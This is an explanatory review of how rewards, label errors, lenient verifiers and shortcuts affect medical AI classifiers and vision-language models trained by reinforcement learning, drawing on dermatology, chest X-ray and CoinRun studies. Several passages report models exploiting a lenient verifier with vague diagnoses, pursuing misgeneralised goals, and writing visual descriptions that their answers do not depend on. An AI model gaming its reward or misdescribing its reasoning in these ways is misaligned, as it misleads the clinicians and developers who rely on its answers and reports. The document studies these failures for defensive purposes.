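If labels are equally likely to be wrong for patients with and without the disease, and that chance is below 50%, then a patient's label is more likely to be positive than negative exactly when the patient is more likely than not to have the disease. With a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise, the best answer is therefore the same as it would be with perfect labels, even if 20% of the labels are wrong.

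Errors concentrated in one kind of lesion can do much more damage than errors spread evenly. Suppose 50 of the clinic's 1,000 lesions look like very early melanoma, 30 of them are melanomas, and the pathologist recorded 12 of those 30 as moles. Only 18 of the 50 are then labelled melanoma, so the classifier gets more reward by dismissing all such lesions, although excising them would be right 60% of the time. This happens even though only 1.2% of the clinic's labels are wrong. If the same 12 errors were spread evenly across all the lesions, the share of this group labelled melanoma would fall only from 60% to about 59.8%.

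The 20-to-1 table changes which labeling errors matter. The classifier would still recommend excising the early lesions, because 36% is far above the 4.8% threshold. But with a threshold this low, evenly spread errors are dangerous. If 5% of all labels are wrong, even a lesion with no chance of being melanoma has a 5% chance of being labeled melanoma, and the best policy is to excise everything. Selective biopsy can cause the opposite error. Suppose 10% of pale, unpigmented lesions are melanomas, but doctors biopsy a random third of the lesions and record the rest as harmless. Only 3.3% of the group is then labeled melanoma, which is below the threshold, so the classifier learns to dismiss them all.

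Experiments with language models also show that the kind of error matters. *Dementia-R1* (2026) trains a model in stages to forecast dementia from clinical notes. Corrupting 70% of the first-stage labels changed the final AUROC by at most half a percentage point. The false values were usually implausible for the patient, so the model's replies rarely matched them, and groups of replies that all failed had no effect on training. This protection would be weaker with only two possible diagnoses, because a wrong label would always match an answer the model can easily give. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that wrong labels clearly lowered accuracy on mathematics problems, and that five newer algorithms did no better than GRPO on the same faulty data.

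### Verifiers for written diagnoses

The simplest verifier compares the model's answer with the reference as strings. This works well when the possible answers are fixed. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) compared a string matcher with a language-model judge on 128,613 answers to closed questions about medical images and found that they agreed 97.9% of the time. In a sample of 150 disagreements, the judge was right 91.3% of the time, often because the matcher had missed a synonym or an unusual format.

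String matching works much less well for open diagnosis. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 1,035 cases without answer options. String matching alone marked GPT-5-mini correct in 50.0% of cases. Its measured accuracy rose to 75.9% when a language-model judge reviewed the diagnoses that the matcher could not settle. As a training reward, the string matcher would have given no credit for many correct diagnoses and taught the model to prefer particular wordings.

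The judge made the opposite mistake, accepting matches it should have rejected. Two resident physicians reviewed 70 of its decisions without seeing its verdicts. They confirmed the match in 46 of their 67 ratings of cases the judge had accepted, and found a valid match in only one of their 68 ratings of cases it had rejected. Most of the disputed matches were related diagnoses, such as an associated condition. If the physicians' confirmation rate held for all the answers the judge added, GPT-5-mini's accuracy would be about 68%.

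Other comparisons are more favourable, but they involve different tasks and different people:

- In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), judges that extracted diagnoses and found their place in a list reached at least 95% precision and 96% recall against an experienced clinician.
- *Adapt or Calibrate?* reports 96.5% agreement on 200 free-form answers, but the human grader was one of the study's authors, who had no medical expertise.
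- *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) compared a judge with one medical student on 600 answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.71, and it was lower for pathology questions, which had longer answers.
- Hua and colleagues compared three judges with one human expert on 50 pathology cases and found an average kappa of 0.72 for lists of diagnoses and 0.65 for final diagnoses.

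The choice of judge can also change the measured accuracy. In the study by Hua and colleagues, the trained model's final accuracy on 110 English-language cases was 28.2%, 39.1% or 41.8%, depending on which of the three judges scored its answers.

As with labels, random errors are easier to deal with than errors that favour a particular answer. Suppose a verifier accepts wrong answers at a rate u and rejects correct ones at a rate v. The expected reward for an answer with probability p of being correct is

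u + (1 − u − v)p.

If u and v add up to less than 1, the answer most likely to be correct still earns the most. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) uses these two error rates to correct the rewards, and the correction worked in tests with artificial random errors on mathematics problems. But the formula assumes the rates are the same for every answer. A verifier might accept "melanocytic lesion", a term that covers both moles and melanomas, whichever is correct. That answer would earn 1 every time, while "melanoma" would average 0.6 on the photograph with a 60% chance of melanoma. Training would favour the vague answer, as Hua and colleagues found.

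### Checks before training

The first check is to have clinicians relabel a sample of cases without seeing the original labels. A random sample can miss errors concentrated in one kind of case. In the clinic with 12 mislabelled early melanomas, a random 100 of the 1,000 lesions would have a 28% chance of containing none, while a sample of 30 from the 50 early-looking lesions would contain about seven. Developers should therefore sample each important kind of lesion separately, and include lesions that nobody biopsied. One new opinion is not enough for early melanoma, given how often the German experts disagreed.

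Language models can reduce the work of checking labels. Ye and colleagues ran a model five times on each case, with access to web search and a calculator but not to the original label. They generally kept an answer if at least four runs agreed, and sent physicians some of the cases where the answer differed most from the original label. Because all five runs use the same model, they can repeat the same mistake, so physicians should also check some cases where the new label matches the original. When the record doesn't contain enough information for a diagnosis, Ye and colleagues recommend changing the label to "not available" and rewarding the model being trained for declining to answer. That model can still learn shortcuts even when the labels are good.

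Developers can test a verifier by giving it deliberately wrong answers and counting how many it accepts. For a melanoma, these could include "atypical mole", "skin lesion", "melanoma or mole" and a list of ten diagnoses. They can also check whether it rejects correct answers in unusual wording, such as an abbreviation or an older name. They should report results separately for each type of answer, because a verifier that accepts 1% of wrong answers overall may accept nearly all the vague ones. A cheaper verifier needs the same test. When Hua and colleagues tried one with 7 billion parameters instead of 32 billion, it nearly halved the cost of judging but made serious mistakes in counting and matching.

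The test also needs repeating during training, because the model's answers change and may come to include wording that earlier tests didn't cover. If the reward rises while clinicians' grades for a sample of the same answers do not, the model is probably exploiting the verifier. Hua and colleagues used different judge models for the final evaluation, so that their model could not score well merely by satisfying the verifier used in training.

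## How a correct reward can teach the wrong feature

Suppose pathologists have confirmed all of the skin clinic's labels, the reward table reflects the doctors' view of harm, and the verifier accepts only correct answers. The classifier can still learn to diagnose melanoma from something other than the lesion, because the reward for a training case depends only on the true condition and the chosen answer. Two classifiers that give the same answers earn the same reward, whichever parts of the photograph they used.

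### Ink in the skin clinic

Surgeons often draw on the skin around a mole they plan to remove. Suppose a clinic has photographs of 100 melanomas and 900 harmless lesions, and ink appears in 90 of the melanoma photographs and 45 of the others. A classifier that labels every marked lesion as melanoma and every unmarked one as harmless is right about 90 melanomas and 855 harmless lesions, or 945 of the 1,000 cases. A classifier that ignores the ink and uses only the lesion's appearance, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, is right about 80 melanomas and 855 harmless lesions, or 935 cases. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the classifier that relies on ink earns more.

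The ink-follower still earns a higher average reward under the 20-to-1 table. It misses 10 melanomas and removes 45 harmless lesions, for an average of −0.245. The classifier that examines the lesion misses 20 melanomas and removes the same number of harmless lesions, for an average of −0.445. A larger penalty for missed melanomas would widen the gap.

Suppose a second clinic has the same mix of lesions but photographs them before anyone marks the skin. There, the classifier that relies on ink labels every lesion benign, so it misses every melanoma but is still right 90% of the time.

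A real network can use both features. If ink and appearance are independent among melanomas, and also among harmless lesions, the chance of melanoma in the first clinic is 97% for marked, suspicious-looking lesions, 30% for those that are only marked, 16% for those that only look suspicious, and 0.2% for the rest. With the 1/0 reward, the threshold for excision is 50%, so the best policy excises only lesions with both features. With the 20-to-1 table, the threshold is 4.8%, so the best policy excises lesions with at least one feature.

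| Rule for excision | Correct answers, clinic with ink | Average 20-to-1 reward, clinic with ink | Melanomas found, clinic without ink | Average 20-to-1 reward, clinic without ink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 945 | −0.245 | 0 of 100 | −2.000 |
| Suspicious-looking | 935 | −0.445 | 80 of 100 | −0.445 |
| Both | 970 | −0.562 | 0 of 100 | −2.000 |
| Either | 910 | −0.128 | 80 of 100 | −0.445 |

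The policy that requires both features uses the lesion's appearance, but in the second clinic it finds no more melanomas than the policy that relies on ink. It learned that a suspicious-looking lesion without ink has a 16% chance of being melanoma, but the chance is 64% where nobody uses ink.

The low threshold of the 20-to-1 table gives some protection here, because the policy still acts on a suspicious appearance alone. But it doesn't prevent unnecessary removals. In a clinic that marked every lesion before photographing it, the same policy would remove every one. Training with standard GRPO would eliminate even this protection, because it cancels the difference between the penalties and returns the threshold to 50%.

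### Why training favours the ink

Ink is also quick for a network to learn, an advantage these totals leave out. It is a bold violet line that looks much the same in every photograph, while melanomas vary in colour, shape and size.

In a simple linear classifier whose weights all start at zero, the first training step changes each weight in proportion to the strength of the feature's signal and how well the feature predicts the label. The classifier then multiplies each weight by the signal again to produce an answer. If ink and an irregular border predict melanoma equally well, but the ink's signal is three times as strong, the ink contributes nine times as much to the answer as the border after the first step.

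After that, the model learns less about the border. With the usual supervised loss, the correction from each case is proportional to 1 minus the probability the model gives to the labelled diagnosis. With two possible diagnoses, this value starts at 0.5. Once the ink has raised the probability of the labelled diagnosis to 99%, the value is only 0.01, so the model learns very little about the lesion from most photographs.

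In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested which of two equally predictive features a program would learn. They trained it to move through mazes to a yellow diagonal line, then placed it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had mostly learned the colour rather than the shape. They expect a program to be more likely to learn a substitute for the intended goal if the substitute uses simpler features, suits the network's design, or appears more often than the goal itself.

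How much a model relies on a shortcut can also depend on how strong the correlation is in the training data. Müller and Berens (2026) found this in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* across several tasks, including the detection of fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays when the diagnosis was correlated with the patient's sex.

Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Classification* that the underlying problem is the diagnosis label, which doesn't specify where in the image the evidence lies. They trained a vision transformer, a common type of image network, to classify breast ultrasound images. It classified them reliably, but the image regions that best matched its overall summary of the image were often outside the lesion. With ResNet-50, an older type of network, the best-matching regions tended to be in the lesion. This evidence is indirect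 because a vision transformer mixes information between regions, so its description of a background region may include information about the lesion.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues produced the standard demonstration of goal misgeneralisation using CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin earned 10 points and everything else earned 0. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved it elsewhere, the trained program still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

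The success rate alone can hide this behaviour. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the program got the relocated coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline program got it in 55.50%, since a character running to the right often hits the coin by accident. The small difference could reflect greater skill at avoiding enemies rather than partial learning of the right goal. The ink-follower's 90% accuracy in the clinic without ink is misleading for the same reason.

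Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from reward misspecification by the reward a program earns when it fails. The program still scores highly if its reward was misspecified, but scores poorly on its own training reward if its goal has misgeneralised. By this test, the ink-follower trained with the 20-to-1 table has misgeneralised, because its average reward drops from −0.245 to −2.000 at the clinic without ink. With the 1/0 reward, both problems are present, and the poor choice of reward hides the failure to generalise because the average drops only from 0.945 to 0.900.

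The boundary with shortcut learning is less clear. Langosco and colleagues' definition requires a program that still acts capably towards some goal, as when the character runs past the coin. A classifier gives a single answer, which is little evidence of a goal, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that failures of capability and of goal are hard to separate in supervised learning. For a single-image classifier, the two terms mostly describe different aspects of the same problem. "Shortcut" refers to the feature that the classifier uses, and "goal misgeneralisation" to what happens when that feature stops predicting the disease. A classifier that relies on ink has therefore learned a shortcut even if every clinic where it is used marks images in the same way.

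Goal misgeneralisation is easier to recognise in a program that takes several steps. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the program earned points only for opening chests, which each needed a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. When later placed in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still detoured to collect keys it could not use. A diagnostic program trained at a hospital with only a few useful tests might likewise learn to order every test available, and keep doing so at a hospital that offers hundreds.

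Shortcuts can also occur together with faulty labels. If surgeons mark only the lesions they intend to biopsy, and the clinic records all the others as harmless, an unmarked melanoma has the wrong label. A classifier that relies on the ink then also earns the full reward when it calls that melanoma harmless, so the reward is misspecified and the classifier has learned a shortcut.

Langosco and colleagues found that the program in CoinRun went for the coin much more reliably when just 2% of training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that a program trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find it wherever it was placed.

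The skin clinic already has a higher proportion of such exceptions, since the ink points to the wrong answer in 55 of the 1,000 cases. However, reaching the coin always earns the full reward, while examining a lesion sometimes gives the wrong diagnosis. Under the 1/0 reward, the ink would have to be wrong in more than 65 cases before a classifier earned more by examining only the lesion than by following only the ink. Shortcuts may therefore be harder to remove in medicine than in games, especially for diseases that are difficult to recognise.

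### Learning which hospital took the image

The best-known medical examples all involve supervised classifiers, and most are several years old. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined test set.

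A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUROC of 0.931 on a test set from both hospitals and 0.815 in Indiana. Its AUROC was only 0.805 among the Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 among the NIH patients. Much of the 0.931 came from telling the two hospitals apart, which doesn't help a doctor decide which patients within one hospital have pneumonia. The lower score in Indiana therefore doesn't show that the network was worse at detecting pneumonia there.

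To test the effect of the correlation, Zech and colleagues created training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. They varied how common pneumonia was at each one but kept the overall rate at 5%:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC, both hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
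| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted the disease, the better the network did on patients from the same two hospitals. The gain did not carry over to Indiana, where scores fell, although that decline is uncertain because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlap.

A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because when Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Training at a single hospital would not have solved it either, because a network could perfectly distinguish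 portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, where pneumonia was less common. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, which Zech and colleagues noticed only after looking through the images themselves.

The first classifiers for COVID-19 could use an even stronger shortcut. Their developers often took all the positive X-rays from one collection and all the negative ones from another, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the disease. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced this approach with 408 positive images, taken mostly from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. The classifiers did well on new images from the same collections but lost half their performance on images from Spain.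 Simpler networks had the same problem.

DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. This was only one pair of images, but swapping random patches of the same size changed the odds much less.

Collecting all the images in one region did not prevent the problem. DeGrave and colleagues also trained classifiers on the Spanish images, and these did poorly on images from the first experiment's collections. The Spanish positives and negatives still came from separate collections, made at different times. A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, compared the sharpness and contrast of positive and negative images in four COVID-19 datasets. It found differences in COVIDx, an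 early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in the three curated by medical professionals. This suggests that careful collection helps, although a dataset can pass both checks and still contain other shortcuts.

### Learning what doctors have already done

Ink and medical devices are a different kind of clue because they show what a doctor has already decided about the patient. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a network approved for sale in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 skin images. The researchers photographed 107 moles and 23 melanomas before and after drawing on the skin with a surgical marker, then cropped the marked photographs to remove the ink.

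| Images | Melanomas found | Moles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 |
| With ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 |
| With ink cropped out | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 |

The same lesions were photographed with and without ink, so the ink is the most likely cause of the 41 extra false alarms. The study suggests that ink was common on melanomas in the training images, but it did not check this. The network had not learned ink alone, because it found almost all the unmarked melanomas. It behaved more like the policy that excises a lesion with either feature. Cropping the images also gave fewer false alarms than photographing the lesions without ink, so the surrounding skin may have contained other misleading features, or the network may have worked better on close-ups.

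Ink caused unnecessary alarms, but a similar shortcut can make a classifier miss the patients who most need a diagnosis. In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space around the lung and can make it collapse. Doctors treat it by inserting a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on the NIH images. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothoraces had one. The network's overall AUROC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Some of the gap may exist because untreated cases are smaller and harder to see. Even so, the network did worse on patients who were not yet being treated, and an untreated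 pneumothorax can be fatal.

This shortcut also affected men and women differently. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that a pneumothorax classifier performed differently for the two sexes when drains were distributed as in the original data. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the data was balanced so that drains were equally common.

Newer networks have the same weakness. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) trained a classifier on X-rays in which 75% of patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 25% of patients without a pneumothorax. Its AUROC was 0.995 on test cases where the presence or absence of a drain matched the diagnosis and 0.23 on the rest. An AUROC of 0.23 is much worse than guessing. The classifier usually ranked a patient with a drain but no pneumothorax above a patient with a pneumothorax but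 no drain. The gap may be smaller in ordinary practice, because Kina and Petersen kept only the images in which another program was most certain whether there was a drain.

The classifier had nevertheless learned something about the lungs. When Kina and Petersen adjusted its scores separately for patients with and without drains, as if pneumothorax were equally common in both groups, the AUROC was 0.73 on both sets of test cases. The skin classifier that requires both features can likewise recognise a suspicious lesion, but it gives an unmarked one too low a probability because most unmarked lesions in the training data were harmless.

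Testing at another hospital might not reveal a shortcut like this. Zech and colleagues point out that a shortcut based on common medical practice may work well everywhere but have little clinical use. Hospitals generally treat pneumothorax with drains, so a drain detector could do well in all of them but would miss a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department. The reward is arguably misspecified here too, because it is the same for a treated pneumothorax as for an undiagnosed one, and doctors need help only with the latter.

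### Signatures that people cannot see

Ink and drains are visible, so a developer who thinks of them can check for them, but other shortcuts are invisible to people. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) notes that networks can identify a patient's sex from a brain scan, which clinicians generally cannot do reliably. If a disease is more common in one sex in the training data, the network can use sex as a shortcut without anyone noticing.

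Recent work has found many such signatures in pathology slides. Hospitals cut, stain and scan tissue differently, and these differences remain in the digital image. Most new pathology classifiers use a foundation model, a large network trained on many slides that converts each image into a list of numbers (its features). Developers then train a small classifier on these features. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises an earlier evaluation of ten foundation models by de Jong and colleagues. Features from nine of the models predicted an image's medical centre with 93% to 99% accuracy. When classifiers based on these features misclassified an image, it was often because the image resembled others from the same centre.

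De Jong and colleagues introduced a robustness index to compare the models. It measures whether the images with the most similar features tend to show the same kind of tissue or come from the same centre. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) uses this index with a benchmark of 28 tissue and cancer types from 34 centres. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that a later analysis of 20 models gave robustness scores between 0.463 and 0.877 and found none fully robust. Models trained on more data tended to score higher. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) examined individual samples instead of averages and also found no model that was robust throughout.

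A signature in the features doesn't prove that a classifier uses it. Achara and colleagues cite research in which medical models contained information about age or sex that did not always affect their predictions. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) therefore varied how strongly the centre predicted the diagnosis in the training data. Accuracy fell across all the models and datasets as the association grew stronger. *A Distributional Robustness Margin* found that shortcuts did less damage when a model's features reflected biology more than the centre. These results suggest that the signature makes a shortcut possible, and the correlation in the training data determines how much the classifier uses it.

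A classifier trained by reward on a foundation model's features can also use a shortcut encoded in those features. For example, if the features that the supervised network supplied to Barata and colleagues' Q-network had encoded a shortcut, the Q-network could have used it.

### Are classifiers trained by reward more prone to shortcuts?

None of these medical studies tested reinforcement learning, and Langosco and colleagues did not compare their programs with supervised ones, so the answer depends mostly on how the methods work. When the labels are known and each case needs only one answer, reinforcement learning and supervised learning give a classifier the same incentive to use the ink.

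A classifier trained with a policy gradient may be slower to abandon a shortcut than one trained with supervised learning, because cases that contradict the shortcut produce smaller corrections. Suppose a classifier has come to rely on ink and gives an unmarked melanoma only a 1% chance of being melanoma. In supervised learning, the correction from this case is 0.99, close to the maximum. With a policy gradient and the 1/0 reward, the average correction is 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01, because the classifier almost never tries the right answer. The 20-to-1 table raises this to 0.2, a fifth of the supervised correction. With GRPO, only 8% of groups of eight replies would contain a correct one, and the model would learn nothing from the case in the other 92%.

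This disadvantage is limited because a Q-network still learns directly from its wrong answers. When it dismisses an unmarked melanoma, the reward of −20 is far below its estimate. Even with stronger corrections, a supervised network may memorise the unmarked melanomas instead of learning the signs of melanoma if the training set contains only ten of them.

Rewarding correct answers can also make a shortcut harder to correct. A well-calibrated supervised classifier would give a suspicious-looking lesion without ink a 16% chance of being melanoma. That estimate is too low for a clinic that doesn't mark lesions with ink, but the clinic could still find those melanomas by lowering its threshold. For the same lesion, the 1/0 reward pushes the policy's probability of answering "excise" towards zero, which leaves much less room to correct the error by changing the threshold.

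Some reinforcement-learning methods, such as proximal policy optimisation, train a second network to estimate the policy's baseline, and the two networks can learn different shortcuts. In the game CoinRun, the second network gave its highest estimates when the character stood at the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the policy kept moving the character right, past the wall, in all 114 trials.

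A reward table that heavily penalises missed disease can make a policy act on weaker evidence from the lesion, as in the ink example, although a supervised classifier with the same threshold would do this too. Starting from a trained vision-language model may slow the learning of a new shortcut such as ink, because GRPO mostly strengthens answers that the model already gives and penalises drift from the original model. But GRPO would also strengthen any shortcut that the model already had.

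Stember and Shalu claim that reinforcement learning discovers general principles. This would be an advantage if true, but their small tests could not show whether the classifier had avoided shortcuts. Varied training does not prevent shortcuts by itself. Langosco and colleagues trained programs on levels that differed in almost every respect except the position of the coin, and the programs still learned the wrong feature because of that one regularity.

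The correlations in the training data probably matter more than whether the classifier learns from labels or rewards, though policy-gradient training seems likely to correct a shortcut more slowly. A direct test would train both kinds of classifier on the same marked photographs, starting from the same network, and compare them on unmarked ones. Vision-language models can sometimes work out the expected answer from the wording of the question, a shortcut that image classifiers don't have, so a test of these models would also have to allow for that.

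## Whether vision-language models rewarded for answers use the image

People who write test questions tend to ask about findings that are present, so a question like "Is there a pneumothorax on this X-ray?" is already a clue to its answer. A vision-language model trained with RLVR may therefore earn its reward from the question's wording alone. Several studies from 2026 tested medical models for this by changing or removing the image and recording the effect on the answers.

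### What the reward checks

*MIRL* (2026), a paper on this kind of training, writes the policy as π(y | I, q), the probability of a reply y given an image I and a question q. The image affects what the model writes, but the usual 1/0 reward only compares the answer with the reference.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a typical medical training recipe in *MedVLThinker*. They started from Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, and trained one version on 16,512 medical exam questions without images and another on 115,456 questions about figures from medical articles, from the PMC-VQA collection. During training, the model wrote eight replies to each question. A reply scored +1 if it was correct and well-formed and −1 otherwise, and GRPO updated the model using these scores.

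Before training, they had a small model answer every question 16 times and dropped the questions it never got right or got right at least seven times. *InfiMed2* (2026) similarly favours questions that the model gets right in three to five of eight tries. These filters select for difficulty, but they don't check whether the answer depends on the image. A question can pass whether the model sometimes guesses the answer from the wording or sometimes recognises the disease. Once the wording is enough for the model to get all eight replies right, GRPO gets no further training signal from that question.

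One of Huang and colleagues' results raised the suspicion that vision-language models rewarded for answers may not use the image. On six benchmarks of questions about medical images, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.5% before training, 53.7% after training with images and 54.9% after training without them. Huang and colleagues blame the quality of PMC-VQA, whose questions an older language model wrote from figure captions. Another possibility is that the benchmarks partly measure skills that don't involve the image.

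### Answering from the wording

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, showed that a model can score well on questions about chest X-rays using only the questions' wording. They trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model they compared and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The training was supervised, but rewarding correct answers likewise encourages a model to learn patterns in the wording.

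They also tested four frontier models on six benchmarks without the images, and the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. That figure overstates the problem because guessing gets some answers right. A model that scores 60% on four-option questions would score 25% by guessing at random without the image, which is 42% of its usual accuracy. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) corrected for guessing on two non-medical benchmarks in *Same Reward, Different Skills*. The correction lowered the share of accuracy kept without images from 83% to 27% on one benchmark and from 85% to 66% on the other.

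How well a model can score without the image depends on the mix of questions. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) gave a text-only medical model 452 questions about findings that were all present. It scored 91.8%, mostly by answering "yes". On 1,400 questions where the finding was present in slightly under half the cases, it scored 46.4%, worse than always answering "no".

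### Three versions of one model

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) tested whether reward training makes a model rely less on the image. They compared the original 7-billion-parameter model with the two versions that Huang and colleagues trained, one on text and one on images. They used 100 questions from each of four benchmarks: PathVQA (pathology), PMC-VQA, and SLAKE and VQA-RAD (both radiology). Each version answered every question with the real image, with a plain grey one, and with a random image from the same benchmark.

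They defined visual reliance as accuracy with the real images minus accuracy with the swapped ones. Image sensitivity is the share of answers that change after the swap, whether or not either answer is right.

| Questions | Version | Accuracy, real image | Accuracy, grey image | Accuracy, swapped image | Visual reliance (points) | Image sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 | Original | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 12.7 | 48.2% |
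| | Text-trained | 56.2% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 10.5 | 50.0% |
| | Image-trained | 58.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% | 10.0 | 39.8% |
| PMC-VQA | Original | 50% | 29% | 25% | 25 | 63% |
| | Text-trained | 44% | 30% | 25% | 19 | 65% |
| | Image-trained | 57% | 48% | 44% | 13 | 55% |
| VQA-RAD | Original | 54% | 44% | 45% | 9 | 43% |
| | Text-trained | 63% | 51% | 49% | 14 | 42% |
| | Image-trained | 63% | 44% | 46% | 17 | 29% |

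Training on images thus raised accuracy slightly but made the answers less sensitive to the image. Both measures of image use fell on PMC-VQA. On VQA-RAD, one rose and the other fell, and Zafar and colleagues conclude that visual reliance alone can't establish whether a model uses the image.

Zafar and colleagues also searched the models' written reasoning for visual claims, which are descriptions such as "irregular" or "upper left" that added information beyond the question. The image-trained version made such claims in 70% of its replies. In 43% of all replies, it made a visual claim but gave the same answer with the swapped image, a pattern they call hallucinated visual reasoning. The rate for the original model was 38%. Among only the replies with a visual claim, the answer stayed the same in 60.9% for the image-trained version and 54.5% for the original.

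### What an unchanged answer means

That name is too strong, because a description of the real image can be accurate even if the model would have given the same answer for a different image. The image-trained version also kept its answer in 60.2% of all cases, so its answers were about as likely to stay the same whether or not it had described the image.

More generally, it is often correct for an answer to stay the same when the image is replaced. In the skin clinic, where 10% of lesions are melanomas, two random photographs show different conditions only 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), so a perfect classifier would have an image sensitivity of 18%. One that tossed a coin for each photograph would have 50%. Lotfinia and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the replacement X-rays by their labels. One model with 119 billion parameters changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the new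 X-ray had the opposite label and 13.6% when it had the same label, so whether it changed its answer barely depended on the finding.

The published rates allow a closer look at the fall in image sensitivity. The original model changed 193 of its 400 answers and the image-trained version changed 159:

| Effect of swapping the image | Original | Image-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer became wrong | 107 | 93 |
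| Wrong answer became right | 56 | 53 |
| Wrong answer became a different wrong answer | 30 | 13 |

Half of the drop of 34 came from the last row. There the model had become less erratic when it was wrong, which is not really a loss of visual skill. The full drop is probably not due to chance, since it is more than twice its standard error even if we treat the two sets of answers as independent samples.

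The rise in accuracy is much less certain, because it amounts to nine more correct answers out of 400. On the full test sets of the same four benchmarks, Huang and colleagues report average accuracies of 62.3% for the original model and 60.6% for the image-trained one. After image training, accuracy rose by six points on PMC-VQA and by less than one point on SLAKE, and fell on the other two. The claim that training made the model more accurate but less grounded therefore depends on a gain that mostly disappears on the full test sets.

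The PathVQA result is weaker still. The text-trained version scored 65% with swapped images and 56% with the real ones. Zafar and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the real images interfered with its answers. But the 95% interval for its visual reliance runs from −21 to +5 points, and the intervals for the other two versions also include zero. With 100 questions, the test could neither establish that the models used the pathology images nor rule out a moderate benefit from them.

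The text-trained version was slightly more sensitive to the image than the original model, which also doesn't fit the simple idea that rewarding answers weakens vision. Zafar and colleagues point out that it kept 81% of its VQA-RAD accuracy with a grey image, but so did the original model (44 out of 54), so training didn't cause that.

The results on PMC-VQA are the clearest sign of a learned shortcut. With the wrong image, the original model answered 25% of questions correctly, which is chance level for four options, while the image-trained version answered 44% correctly. This gain is too large to be luck and much larger than the seven-point gain with the real images. On the other three benchmarks, average accuracy with swapped images barely changed, from 50.0% to 50.3%. The model seems to have learned patterns in the questions of its training collection that were of little use elsewhere.

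### Removing the image altogether

Four months later, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, reported how the same versions did with no image attached. The main purpose of the follow-up was to test a reward for changing the answer when the image changes, but the results for the older versions are striking:

| Version | Real image | Grey image | No image |
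|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 43.5% | 34.5% |
| Text-trained | 56.3% | 44.8% | 47.0% |
| Image-trained | 58.8% | 46.3% | 54.8% |

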